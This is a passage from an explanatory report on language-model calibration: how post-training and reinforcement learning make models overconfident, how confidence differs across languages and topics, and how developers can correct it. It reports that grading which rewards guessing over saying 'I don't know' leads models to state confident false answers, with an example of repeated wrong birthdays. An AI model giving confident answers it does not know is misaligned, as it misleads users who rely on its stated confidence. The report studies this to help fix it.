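| Qwen3, 30 billion | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Post-training caused most of the increase, about 13 points on average, and the chat format added almost 3. Accuracy rose by nearly 4 points with post-training and by another 1 with the chat format. After post-training, the larger model in each family was better calibrated than the smaller one, but even the best had an ECE almost twice that of its base model. The ECE figures cover the probabilities of all four options, so they aren't directly comparable with an ECE for the chosen answer alone.

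The researchers then tested whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. They showed each model a question with an answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and measured the model's confidence in three ways. Average confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 points higher when it appeared as the model's own. The effect was small in Llama 3.1 70B, whose stated confidence differed by only 1.5 points. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced ECE by 10 to 26 points on average without further training, though the models generally remained overconfident. An application could do this with one extra query.

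Asking a model how sure it is doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its output probabilities, but in the six newer models, stated percentages were worse calibrated than output probabilities. The tests differ, though. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option in turn, including the three wrong ones, so a model also had to give low confidence to answers it might never have chosen.

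They also attribute overconfidence to reward models, which often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports on reinforcement learning with rewards adjusted to counter this. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 20.8 points after supervised fine-tuning, 17.3 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.6 with the more effective adjustment. But on school mathematics without written working, ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning, with 88.4 points compared with 86.1. Both figures were high because the models were very confident but got only about one problem in nine right.

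### Tests that reward guessing

The way developers grade models can also make the models less likely to express doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is unsure will therefore score higher on average by guessing than by answering "I don't know".

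Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 3 right. The guesser scores 73 and the other model 70, although the guesser has made 27 false statements. A developer that chooses between training methods by such scores will pick the one that produced the guesser. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, want the main existing tests to stop penalising abstention, because adding a few specialised tests would leave this incentive in place.

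They illustrate the problem by asking the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Asking repeatedly would have exposed the model's uncertainty, but a user who asked once would have seen only a precise date. The incentive to guess can therefore make a model's stated confidence unreliable even where its underlying probabilities still contain useful information.

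Perfect calibration wouldn't prevent false statements either. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern the model could use to infer them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes post-training as a way to reduce such errors, though it makes the model somewhat less calibrated. Many users would accept that tradeoff, but it is riskier when they use the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

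### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Training a model with rewards from a program that grades final answers can make it overconfident, even though the program doesn't favor confident wording as raters do. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, on mathematics problems. Its average confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from about 88% to above 98%.

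The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. If a problem has several correct solutions, the model can get the full reward by putting all its probability on one of them. This is harmless on a problem the model always solves, because 100% is then the right confidence. But the model is overconfident if it is just as certain about a new problem that it gets wrong.

Across five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and calibration improved as measured by ECE, which fell from 31.1 to 24.8 points. Ma and colleagues warn that ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises, so they also calculated the error for only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. That error rose from 31.2 to 36.2 points. It is larger than the ECE, which is impossible under their published formula, so they probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone. AUROC fell from 79.6% to 74.9%,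 meaning the trained model's confidence was less useful for identifying its wrong answers.

### Overconfidence in languages absent from the tuning data

Overconfidence can also carry over between languages. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train three base models on data in high-resource languages. They then tested the models on two sets of translated multiple-choice questions, GlobalMMLU (42 languages, four options per question) and MMLU-ProX (29 languages, up to ten options). They measured confidence by comparing the probabilities of the options.

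In Yoruba, which did not appear in the tuning data, the models' confidence rose while their accuracy stayed the same. This is probably because fine-tuning changes parameters that all languages share, so the model learns to commit to an answer in any language. But English conversations contain little of the knowledge or vocabulary that would help it answer correctly in Yoruba.

Huang and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which changes the target during fine-tuning. Normally, the loss keeps falling until the model gives the right token a probability of 100%. With a smoothing rate $s$ and $K$ possible tokens, the target becomes

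$$1 - s + \frac{s}{K} \text{ for the right token}, \qquad \frac{s}{K} \text{ for each of the others}$$

With four options and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target probability is 92.5% for the right option and 2.5% for each of the others. A language model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, so the right token's target is just over 90%. With smoothing, giving that token a higher probability than its target raises the loss. The table shows the average ECE, in points, after tuning on two public datasets, OpenHermes and the Tülu 3 mixture. Runs with smoothing used a rate of 0.1.

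| Model and tuning data | GlobalMMLU: base | Tuned | Tuned with smoothing | MMLU-ProX: base | Tuned | Tuned with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 5.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 17.1 | 8.7 |
| Gemma2-2B, Tülu 3 | 5.1 | 18.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 3 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 14.3 | 16.3 | 14.8 |
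| Mistral 7B, OpenHermes | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 15.0 | 13.2 | 11.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Tülu 3 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 15.0 | 12.9 | 10.7 |

The largest change was in Gemma2-2B after tuning on OpenHermes. Its accuracy on GlobalMMLU rose from 32.6% to 37.2%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 5.1 to 31.7 points. With smoothing, the ECE was 4.4 points, slightly better than the base model's, and accuracy was only 0.2 points lower than without smoothing. Developers need no data in Yoruba or any other low-resource language to get this benefit.

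Mistral changed much less. Its ECE rose by 1.2 to 2.5 points on GlobalMMLU and fell by about 2 points on MMLU-ProX, even without smoothing. Huang and colleagues report that calibration worsened consistently across languages, which fits their averages for GlobalMMLU but not Mistral's results on MMLU-ProX.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, who found supervised fine-tuning much less harmful than preference tuning. They compared a base model with a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version that had also been through DPO. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. They attribute this to the next-token loss, which supervised fine-tuning keeps and which DPO does not use. That loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often things occur.

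That explanation covers only questions like those in the tuning data. Huang and colleagues tuned their models on general instructions and tested them on exam questions in dozens of languages, which they treat as outside the tuning data. Tuning can lower the loss on English conversations while making calibration worse on Yoruba exam questions.

Nakkiran and colleagues made their comparison on Mistral 7B, which changed least of the models in the multilingual tests. The two studies roughly agree where they overlap, and most of the apparent conflict comes from Gemma. They also measured confidence differently, one by sampling free answers and the other from the probabilities of fixed options. So supervised fine-tuning can be less harmful than preference tuning and still cause serious overconfidence in some models and languages.

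### General repairs and how far they carry

Label smoothing lowers confidence whether or not the model is right. This works when the model is overconfident nearly everywhere, but could make it underconfident in a language or subject where it is almost always correct. Smoothing may also work less well after preference tuning. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned preference-tuned models with smoothing, ECE fell only from 19.5 to 19.0 points in a Llama model and from 20.1 to 18.7 in Mistral. The data and tests were different, so this doesn't prove that the drops were small because smoothing came after preference tuning.

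Their repair, calibration-aware fine-tuning, gives a preference-tuned model another round of supervised fine-tuning, with the loss computed only on the letter of the right answer. They trained on 3,000 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, medicine and elementary science. On new questions from the same sources, ECE fell to between 2.4 and 6.5 points. A model judge rated the repaired models' answers to open-ended prompts about as good as the original models' answers.

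They tested the repair on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions outside its training data. They compared the repair with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one number fitted on questions with known answers.

| ECE on ARC-Challenge, in points | After preference tuning | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu version) | 12.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
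| Vicuna 7B | 8.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.2 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

Both repairs carried over to school science questions, but fine-tuning was clearly better for only two of the four models. For the other two, a single fitted number did as well or slightly better. The test was fairly easy, since the science questions were similar to the training questions and had the same multiple-choice format.

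A variant that also trained the models on the text of the questions raised the Llama model's accuracy on the original sources from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 9.0 points. On ARC-Challenge, the model was no more accurate than with the simpler method, at about 80%, so most of the extra accuracy was specific to the sources it had trained on.

Developers can also include calibration in the reward. The model states a confidence $c$ with its answer, and a program compares it with the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The choice of penalty matters. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time. If the penalty is the plain distance between $c$ and $y$, stating 70% costs 0.42 on average and stating 100% costs only 0.30, so the reward favours overconfidence. The squared distance used in the Brier score avoids this. If the chance of being right is $p$, the average penalty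 is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $c = p$. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. If the program subtracts it from the ordinary reward for a correct answer, the average total is $p^2 - (c-p)^2$. The model then does best by being right as often as possible and stating how often that is.

Ma and colleagues compared a reward of this kind, called RLCR, with ordinary reinforcement learning. With RLCR, the ECE of stated confidence across the five mathematics tests fell from 37.2 to 13.9 points, while average accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.5%. Accuracy fell more on the 2024 AIME problems, from 40.0% to 32.8%. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict as training aims in an overconfident model, because the changes that make right answers more likely also tend to raise confidence.

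Their alternative applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the answer, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. They base the target for that confidence partly on the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same problem. If five of eight attempts succeed, that part of the target is 62.5%. This method reached an ECE of 12.8 points with an accuracy of 60.8%, so it avoided most of the trade-off. It also worked for programming after separate training on programming problems. They tested each model only on the subject it was trained on, so the results don't show whether a model calibrated on mathematics would also be calibrated on history.

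*CALIBER* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that trains a model's confidence both before and after reasoning. The method had a lower ECE than the best method that used a single confidence figure on all four tests for a model with 7 billion parameters, and on three of four for one with 30 billion. None of the other methods beat it on both ECE and AUROC.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes a broader test across subjects. The researchers used reinforcement learning to improve how Llama 2 7B expresses confidence in longer answers, then measured the result by having a simulated reader answer questions with the help of the model's text. They trained the model on trivia questions and also tested it on Jeopardy questions, science exams and biomedical questions. The small model had a better ECE than GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. This is an encouraging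 sign that calibration transfers between subjects, but the simulated reader was a program and may not interpret "probably" as a patient or a doctor would.

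## How much does calibration differ between languages and between topics?

In the open models tested, confidence is usually a better guide to accuracy in English than in other languages. The gap varies with the model, the type of question and how researchers measure the model's confidence. Calibration also differs between topics, but no subject is consistently the best or the worst. There is much less evidence on the newest commercial models, and most of it concerns how often they answer wrongly or decline to answer.

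### What an average can hide

Opposite errors in two languages can cancel out in a pooled ECE even when one language is much more common. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in every answer. Three quarters of the questions are in English, where it is right 90% of the time, and a quarter are in Swahili, where it is right 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero, although the model is 10 points underconfident in English and 30 points overconfident in Swahili.

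In 1,000 questions, a quarter of them in Swahili and the rest in English, this model would make 75 mistakes in English and 125 in Swahili. If a company skips human review whenever the model's confidence is above 75%, all 200 mistakes reach users, and Swahili speakers receive most of them.

The pooled figure also changes with the mix of users. If half the questions were in Swahili, overall accuracy would be 70% and the ECE would be 10 points, even with the same model. A developer therefore has to measure each language and each topic separately.

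### Exam questions in 15 languages

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering eight model families and more than 100 languages. The researchers first tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on MMMLU, a human translation of the MMLU exam into 14 other languages. They used 1,000 questions in each language and took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence.

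| Model | ECE in English | ECE in other languages | AUROC in English | AUROC in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 80.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 66.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 78.2% | 70.2% |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 71.1% | 57.4% |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 74.7% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 73.8% | 63.7% |
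| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 64.7% | 56.4% |

ECE was lower in English for every model except Olmo3, which was badly calibrated in English too. For Qwen3, Phi and Olmo3, the margins of error for English and the other languages overlap, so the difference is clear in only five models. AUROC was higher in English for all eight models, and the margins of error overlap only for Olmo3.

Training on more languages may narrow the gap. Qwen3's developers pretrained it on 119 languages, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5, and the difference in ECE fell from 5.5 points to 1.6. But Qwen3 also had twice as much training text, so the number of languages may not be the reason. Cohere built Aya for multilingual use, but its ECE outside English was still higher than Llama's.

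The models also erred in different directions. Aya had an average confidence of 76.9% and was right less than half the time. Llama was underconfident outside English, with an average confidence of 34.5% and an accuracy of 41.2%.

Some of Llama's underconfidence may come from how its confidence was measured. Its average confidence was 24.0% in Japanese and 23.2% in Chinese, but if the probabilities of four options add up to 100%, the most probable one must have at least 25%. The calculation therefore probably included other tokens, such as a Japanese character that the model might have started its answer with.

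### Problems with the largest figures

Llama's worst ECE was 41.9 points, in Chinese. Its accuracy there was 23.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration when accuracy is at or below that level. Yoruba had the lowest ECE outside English, at 8.2 points, but the model's accuracy was 27.4%, barely above chance. Its confidence was also low, which is of little use to someone who wants an answer in Yoruba. The other twelve languages have an average ECE of 23.2 points, so Chinese and Yoruba don't explain the gap with English.

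A more serious problem is that some of the published figures contradict each other. For any set of answers, ECE can't be larger than the average distance between confidence and outcome, and that distance can't be larger than the square root of the Brier score:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat{p}_i - y_i| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{BS}}$$

ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. Mistral's Brier score in Hindi was 0.062, which limits its ECE to 25 points, but the published figure is 39.8. The ECE is above its limit in ten of the 90 published pairs of ECE and Brier score, all in languages where the model's accuracy was below 14%. Llama's published ECE in Chinese is also too high, because its average confidence was 22.2% when it was right and 23.6% when it was wrong, which limits the ECE to about 36 points.

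One possible explanation is that the calculation gave every confidence bin the same weight, although the usual formula weights bins by size. A bin with three answers would then count as much as one with 500. This would tend to inflate the ECE in languages where a model rarely has high confidence, which for Llama are most languages other than English.

The gap between English and the other languages is smaller on a simpler measure. Llama's accuracy and average confidence differed by about 2.5 points in English and by an average of 6.7 points in the other languages. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the test on a smaller sample with two other ways of scoring the answers. When Llama wrote out its chosen letter, the ECE was 6.7 points in English and 12.2 in the other languages. When they scored the full text of each option, it was 20.1 and 27.0. Llama seems to be better calibrated in English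 on these questions, but the gap is probably smaller than the fivefold difference in the main table.

### Languages the model barely knows

Belebele, a reading comprehension test, has the same passages and questions in 122 languages and variants. Zhou and colleagues sampled 400 questions in each. Llama's ECE was 4.0 points in English and 10.9 on average. Both figures are within the limit set by the Brier score.

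Khmer, Armenian, Georgian and Burmese account for much of that average. In these four languages, accuracy was between 0.2% and 4%, and the ECE was above 60 points. Random guessing would get about 25%, so Llama probably wasn't answering with one of the four letters. Without these languages, the average ECE is about 9 points.

| Language | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8% | 4.0 | 87.9% |
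| Spanish | 84.0% | 5.8 | 79.3% |
| German | 86.8% | 13.4 | 72.3% |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 8.1 | 75.0% |
| Japanese | 66.5% | 29.9 | 73.3% |
| Kinyarwanda | 34.8% | 4.7 | 63.3% |
| Lao | 32.5% | 2.1 | 59.5% |
| Georgian | 1.5% | 68.4 | 6.0% |

Llama is better calibrated in Lao than in English if measured only by ECE. It gets about a third of the Lao questions right, and its average confidence is about the same. But its AUROC is below 60%, so its confidence is little help in telling which answers are right. In Japanese, Llama is twice as accurate as in Lao and its confidence separates right from wrong answers fairly well, but that confidence is off by about 30 points.

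Zhou and colleagues compared Llama's results with each language's share of Common Crawl. Languages with more text tended to have better Brier scores (correlation −0.59) and higher AUROC (correlation 0.66). They also cite a 2022 study by Ahuja and colleagues, which found that older multilingual models were poorly calibrated, especially in low-resource languages such as Swahili.

However, the Brier score partly measures accuracy. If a model's confidence always equals its average accuracy $a$, the score is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.23 at an accuracy of 35% and 0.11 at 88%. Languages with more text would therefore tend to have better Brier scores even if the model were perfectly calibrated in all of them. The AUROC result is stronger evidence, but AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, rather than how closely confidence matches accuracy. Neither correlation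 shows that ECE falls as a language's share of the web rises, and the results for Japanese and Lao show the opposite pattern.

### Questions without answer options

Because most people don't ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama without answer options, on factual questions in seven languages and school mathematics in eight. They measured confidence in four ways, including the average probability of the tokens in the answer, a follow-up question asking whether the answer was correct, and a rating from 1 to 9. Averaged over the four methods, the ECE on factual questions was 17.6 points in English and 35.4 in the other languages. In mathematics, it was 14.7 in English and 30.1 in the others.

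The mathematics results suggest why. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. The table gives this sum for the token probabilities.

| Language | Accuracy in mathematics | ECE, token probabilities | Accuracy plus ECE | ECE, follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.6% | 18.9 | 84.5% | 11.0 |
| Spanish | 56.4% | 27.8 | 84.2% | 13.0 |
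| Japanese | 44.0% | 40.0 | 84.0% | 17.1 |
| Thai | 36.4% | 48.4 | 84.8% | 12.2 |
| Bengali | 14.0% | 73.3 | 87.3% | 12.2 |

Llama's confidence seems to have been about 85% in every language, while its accuracy ranged from 66% to 14%. On the factual questions, its estimated confidence was between 64% and 69% in all seven languages, although its accuracy ranged from 52.0% in English to 18.4% in Japanese.

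The follow-up question worked much better in mathematics. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it must have been at least 54% in English and at most 27% in Bengali. Zhou and colleagues argue that results were similar across languages because the follow-up question was always in English, which outweighed the effect of the problem's language. But if the model's confidence hadn't depended on the answer, it would have been the same across languages and the ECE in Bengali would have been far higher. It seems more likely that Llama could partly recognise its bad Bengali solutions when asked about them in English. The method did less well on factual questions, with an ECE of 19.2 points in English and 31.7 in other languages.

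Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident also depends on the type of question. Llama got 43% of the Japanese exam questions right with an average confidence of 24%, and 44% of the Japanese mathematics problems right with a confidence of about 84%. Neither test shows that Llama is generally underconfident or overconfident in Japanese.

The factual test may exaggerate the differences. A program marked an answer as correct if it contained a listed answer or was part of one, so a correct Japanese or Thai answer with an unlisted spelling could count as wrong. The mathematics test compared numbers, so this mistake is less likely there.

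### Larger and newer models

A larger model was not better calibrated in the exam test. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had an average ECE of 23.5 points across the 15 languages, compared with 22.4 for the 8-billion version on a similar sample. Zhou and colleagues ran the larger model at reduced numerical precision, and the doubts about their ECE calculation may apply here too.

Users usually can't see the internal probabilities of today's leading commercial models, so developers tend to test factual honesty by counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on multilingual factual honesty, separate from its section on ordinary factual questions.

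*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web digest of Anthropic's card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from an extended version of Google's ECLeKTic test in 12 languages. The questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them, so the model often has to use knowledge it learned in one language to answer in another.

Mythos Preview answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time and gave a wrong answer 12.1% of the time, the lowest rate among the models compared. If the remaining 32.7% were correct, about 27% of its answers other than "Unsure" were wrong.

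The digest calls the model "well-calibrated" based on these figures, but they don't establish that. To know whether the model said "Unsure" at the right times, someone would have to make it guess on those questions and check how often it was right. If it got most of them right, it was too cautious. The average over 12 languages could also hide a language in which the model guesses far more often, as the pooled figure hid Swahili.

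### Differences between topics

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported that models had some ability to evaluate their own answers, but that this ability didn't carry over reliably to unfamiliar tasks. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) cites it as one source for that limitation.

A comparison of four subjects shows that it is hard to identify the topics on which a model is badly calibrated. In *MLINGCONF*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on trivia, school mathematics, common sense and science. They used GPT-4 to translate the English questions into Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai, and removed those whose translations didn't match. They measured confidence from the token probabilities, by asking the model whether its answer was true, and by asking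 it to state its confidence as a number. Both models are now old, but few studies report results by subject, language and method together. The table gives Llama's ECE in English and Thai.

| Subject | Token probabilities: English | Thai | Asked if true: English | Thai | Stated figure: English | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10.7 | 36.8 | 18.4 | 37.0 | 24.7 | 40.2 |
| School mathematics | 22.3 | 28.5 | 14.5 | 12.9 | 50.1 | 34.9 |
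| Common sense | 13.6 | 42.2 | 34.0 | 29.9 | 28.2 | 37.2 |
| Science | 13.4 | 36.1 | 19.3 | 41.1 | 24.1 | 40.7 |

In English, mathematics had the worst calibration of the four subjects by token probabilities and by stated confidence, but the best when the model judged, in response to a follow-up question, whether its answer was true. A developer would therefore focus on mathematics if it measured only stated confidence, but on common sense if it used the follow-up question.

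Calibration also depends on the kind of question that is common in a subject. For *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,000 English questions about awards, political offices, administrative regions, mathematics, rivers and languages, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. A question might ask for one person who won a certain prize between two dates, and a longer period would allow more correct names.

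Repeated sampling can underestimate a model's confidence when a question has more than one good answer. Suppose a user asks for an over-the-counter drug for a headache, and in 20 attempts a model suggests ibuprofen 12 times, paracetamol six times and something unsuitable twice. 90% of its answers are good. But if it tells the user to take paracetamol, repeated sampling puts its confidence at only 30%, because only six of the 20 attempts suggested that drug.

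Wang and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 became underconfident when questions had several correct answers. On questions with one correct answer, its accuracy was 48.0% and its confidence, measured by sampling, was 51.3%. With six correct answers, accuracy rose to 61.7% and confidence fell to 35.9%, so the model went from about 3 points overconfident to 26 points underconfident. Confidence fell by only about 6 points in the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because it had learned fewer of the possible answers and so kept repeating the same ones.

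When the 70-billion-parameter model stated its confidence directly, the stated figures averaged 92% to 95%, however many correct answers a question had, so the model was badly overconfident by this method and underconfident by another on the same questions. The pattern was similar in all six subjects, although confidence from sampling fell less in harder ones such as administrative regions. An apparent difference in calibration between two subjects, such as medicine and history, could therefore partly reflect how often their questions have more than one good answer.

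For newer models, the closest thing to a comparison by subject comes from tests of factual knowledge. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on the AA-Omniscience Index, which rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones. The model also came first on the test's accuracy measure, but 15th on its measure of how well models avoid giving a wrong answer when they don't know the right one.

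These two rankings can differ. For example, one model might answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly, answer 20 wrongly and decline 10, while another answers 50 correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 40. The first gives a wrong answer to two thirds of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, compared with a fifth for the second. But the first still scores higher, by 50 to 40, on an index that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer.

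Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, also assesses knowledge in particular fields and programming languages, and Fable 5 had the greatest breadth of the models tested. That breadth is a reason to expect good answers in many fields, but a model that knows a lot about law can still invent a case when it doesn't know the answer. To find out where the model guesses too much, a developer would need its rates of wrong answers and refusals in each field.

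### When language and topic interact

Results from Xue and colleagues suggest that a model's error in Thai varies too much between subjects for a single correction to fit them all. By token probabilities, Llama's ECE was 26 points higher in Thai than in English on trivia but only 6 points higher on mathematics. By stated confidence, it was 15 points better calibrated on mathematics in Thai than in English.

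They conclude that calibration is significantly better in English than in other languages on general subjects. This holds for GPT-3.5, whose average ECE was 23.0 points in English, about 30 in Chinese, Japanese and French, and 41.1 in Thai. It doesn't hold for Llama in French, where the average was 22.6 points compared with 22.8 in English. AUROC hardly differed between the five languages for either model. In the larger study by Zhou and colleagues, it was clearly higher in English for most models. The choice of languages may explain some of this difference, since four of the five are high-resource and Zhou and colleagues also included Yoruba, Swahili and Bengali.

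The advantage of English can disappear when a question is about a particular culture. Xue and colleagues used GPT-4 to write roughly 200 questions for each of five places (Britain and the United States together, France, China, Japan and Thailand), covering society, history and geography. They translated all the questions into all five languages and kept 857 after checking. Models generally had the highest accuracy and the most reliable confidence when the question was in the language of the place it was about.

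A Japanese speaker who asks about a local festival in Japanese may therefore get a more reliable answer than an English speaker who asks the same thing in English, even if English has the better average. This is likely in part because Japanese web pages cover Japanese festivals in more detail. However, GPT-4 wrote the questions, so they probably favour facts prominent enough for an American company's model to have learned. Questions from people who live in these places could give a different result.

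### Who bears the cost of unreliable confidence

Companies can save money by having a small model answer every question first and passing only the answers with the lowest confidence to a larger model. If the small model is less confident in one language than in another at the same accuracy, speakers of that language get more help from the larger model than they need, and everyone else gets less.

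Hossen and colleagues tested this arrangement with three pairs of models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The smaller models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the larger ones had 3 to 4 billion. The models did three tasks in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu: reading comprehension, sorting texts by topic, and answering exam questions that require knowledge and reasoning. The researchers measured confidence as the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices.

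The method worked on two of the three tasks. When the system passed on half the questions, choosing them by confidence rather than at random raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 points on reading comprehension and by 2.5 to 5.6 points on sorting texts. On the exam questions, only the Llama pair did better than random choice, by 1.1 points.

The small models were often confidently wrong on those exam questions. Even among the most confident fifth of their answers, between 63% and 86% were wrong. The larger models could have corrected many of the mistakes, but the small models' confidence barely indicated which ones. A system that used the larger model exactly where it would help could have reached 33% to 36% accuracy, while the confidence-based system reached 20% to 25%.

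The system also passed on different shares of questions in different languages because it ranked questions in all four together. The largest gap between two languages was 30 percentage points, for the Qwen3 pair on reading comprehension. English usually had the lowest share, averaging 44%, compared with 53% for Bangla, 52% for Urdu and 51% for Hindi. But Bangla had the lowest share in three of the nine combinations of task and model family, and Urdu in one.

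Hossen and colleagues then gave each language the same share. This raised average accuracy in English from 61.1% to 62.5% and lowered it in the other three languages by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Overall accuracy barely changed in most cases.

They conclude that ranking all the questions together most clearly disadvantages English, although it doesn't consistently disadvantage any language. But English speakers got the most accurate answers under either system, and giving each language an equal share of the help moved help from languages with lower accuracy to English. For Qwen3 on reading comprehension, the accuracy of the worst-served language fell from 58.1% to 56.3%.

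## Can confidence be corrected for one language or topic at a time?

A developer can correct a model's confidence for a single language or topic if they have graded answers from that group and can tell which new questions belong to it. The simplest way is to fit a separate temperature or correction curve for each group. Other methods use the model's internal layers or its written reasoning, and these can also make confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer with no graded answers can match the tuned model's confidence to the base model's, which has worked well across subjects. Training on graded answers in another language has worked less well.

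All these methods correct a number attached to the answer. They don't change how certain the answer sounds.

| Method | Graded answers needed | Must the developer know a new question's group? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate temperature | In each group | Yes | Raw scores |
| Separate correction curve | In each group | Yes | Confidence |
| Layers chosen for each language (LACE) | In each language | Yes | Internal layers |
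| Multicalibration | Covering every group | Yes | Confidence, plus written reasoning in one version |
| Classifier trained on internal layers in one language | In that language | No | Internal layers |
| Matching the base model | None | Only if each group has its own temperature | Raw scores from both models |

### Why one temperature isn't enough

Temperature scaling turns the raw score $z_i$ of each option into a probability with a single fitted number $\tau$, the temperature:

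$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The developer picks the temperature that gives the right answers to a set of graded questions the highest probability.

Suppose a model chooses between two options with 80% confidence in both German and Tamil, but is right 90% of the time in German and 60% in Tamil. A temperature of 0.63 would raise its confidence to 90% for German, and a temperature of 3.4 would lower it to 60% for Tamil. A single temperature fitted to equal numbers of questions in each language would be 1.26, which lowers confidence to 75% in both. The pooled ECE falls from 5 points to zero, because 75% is the overall accuracy. But confidence is now 15 points too low in German and 15 too high in Tamil. Before the correction, it was 10 points too low in German and 20 too high in Tamil, so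 the average error across the two languages is still 15 points.

A more flexible curve would have the same problem. Any rule that looks only at the confidence must treat both languages alike.

Zhou and colleagues tried a shared temperature on the exam questions in 15 languages. It lowered the average ECE of Aya, which was overconfident in nearly every language, from 24.4 to 15.4 points. For Llama 3.1, whose errors differed between English and the other languages, the ECE rose slightly, from 22.4 to 23.4 points.

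### A separate correction for each group

Separate temperatures solve the German and Tamil problem completely. They also help a company that chooses which answers to check by ranking them all together. If every answer has 80% confidence, the pooled AUROC is 50%. If German answers have 90% confidence and Tamil answers have 60%, it is 70%. Within each language, the AUROC stays at 50% because every answer in that language still has the same confidence.

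Isotonic regression is a common alternative when correcting confidence with a single number is too crude. It fits a curve that never falls as the original confidence increases. Suppose equal numbers of answers at 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% confidence are right 40%, 55%, 50% and 75% of the time. Accuracy drops between the 60% and 70% groups, so the method merges them and assigns 52.5% to both. The curve can correct overconfidence at one level and underconfidence at another, but it needs enough graded answers at each level to avoid fitting chance variation.

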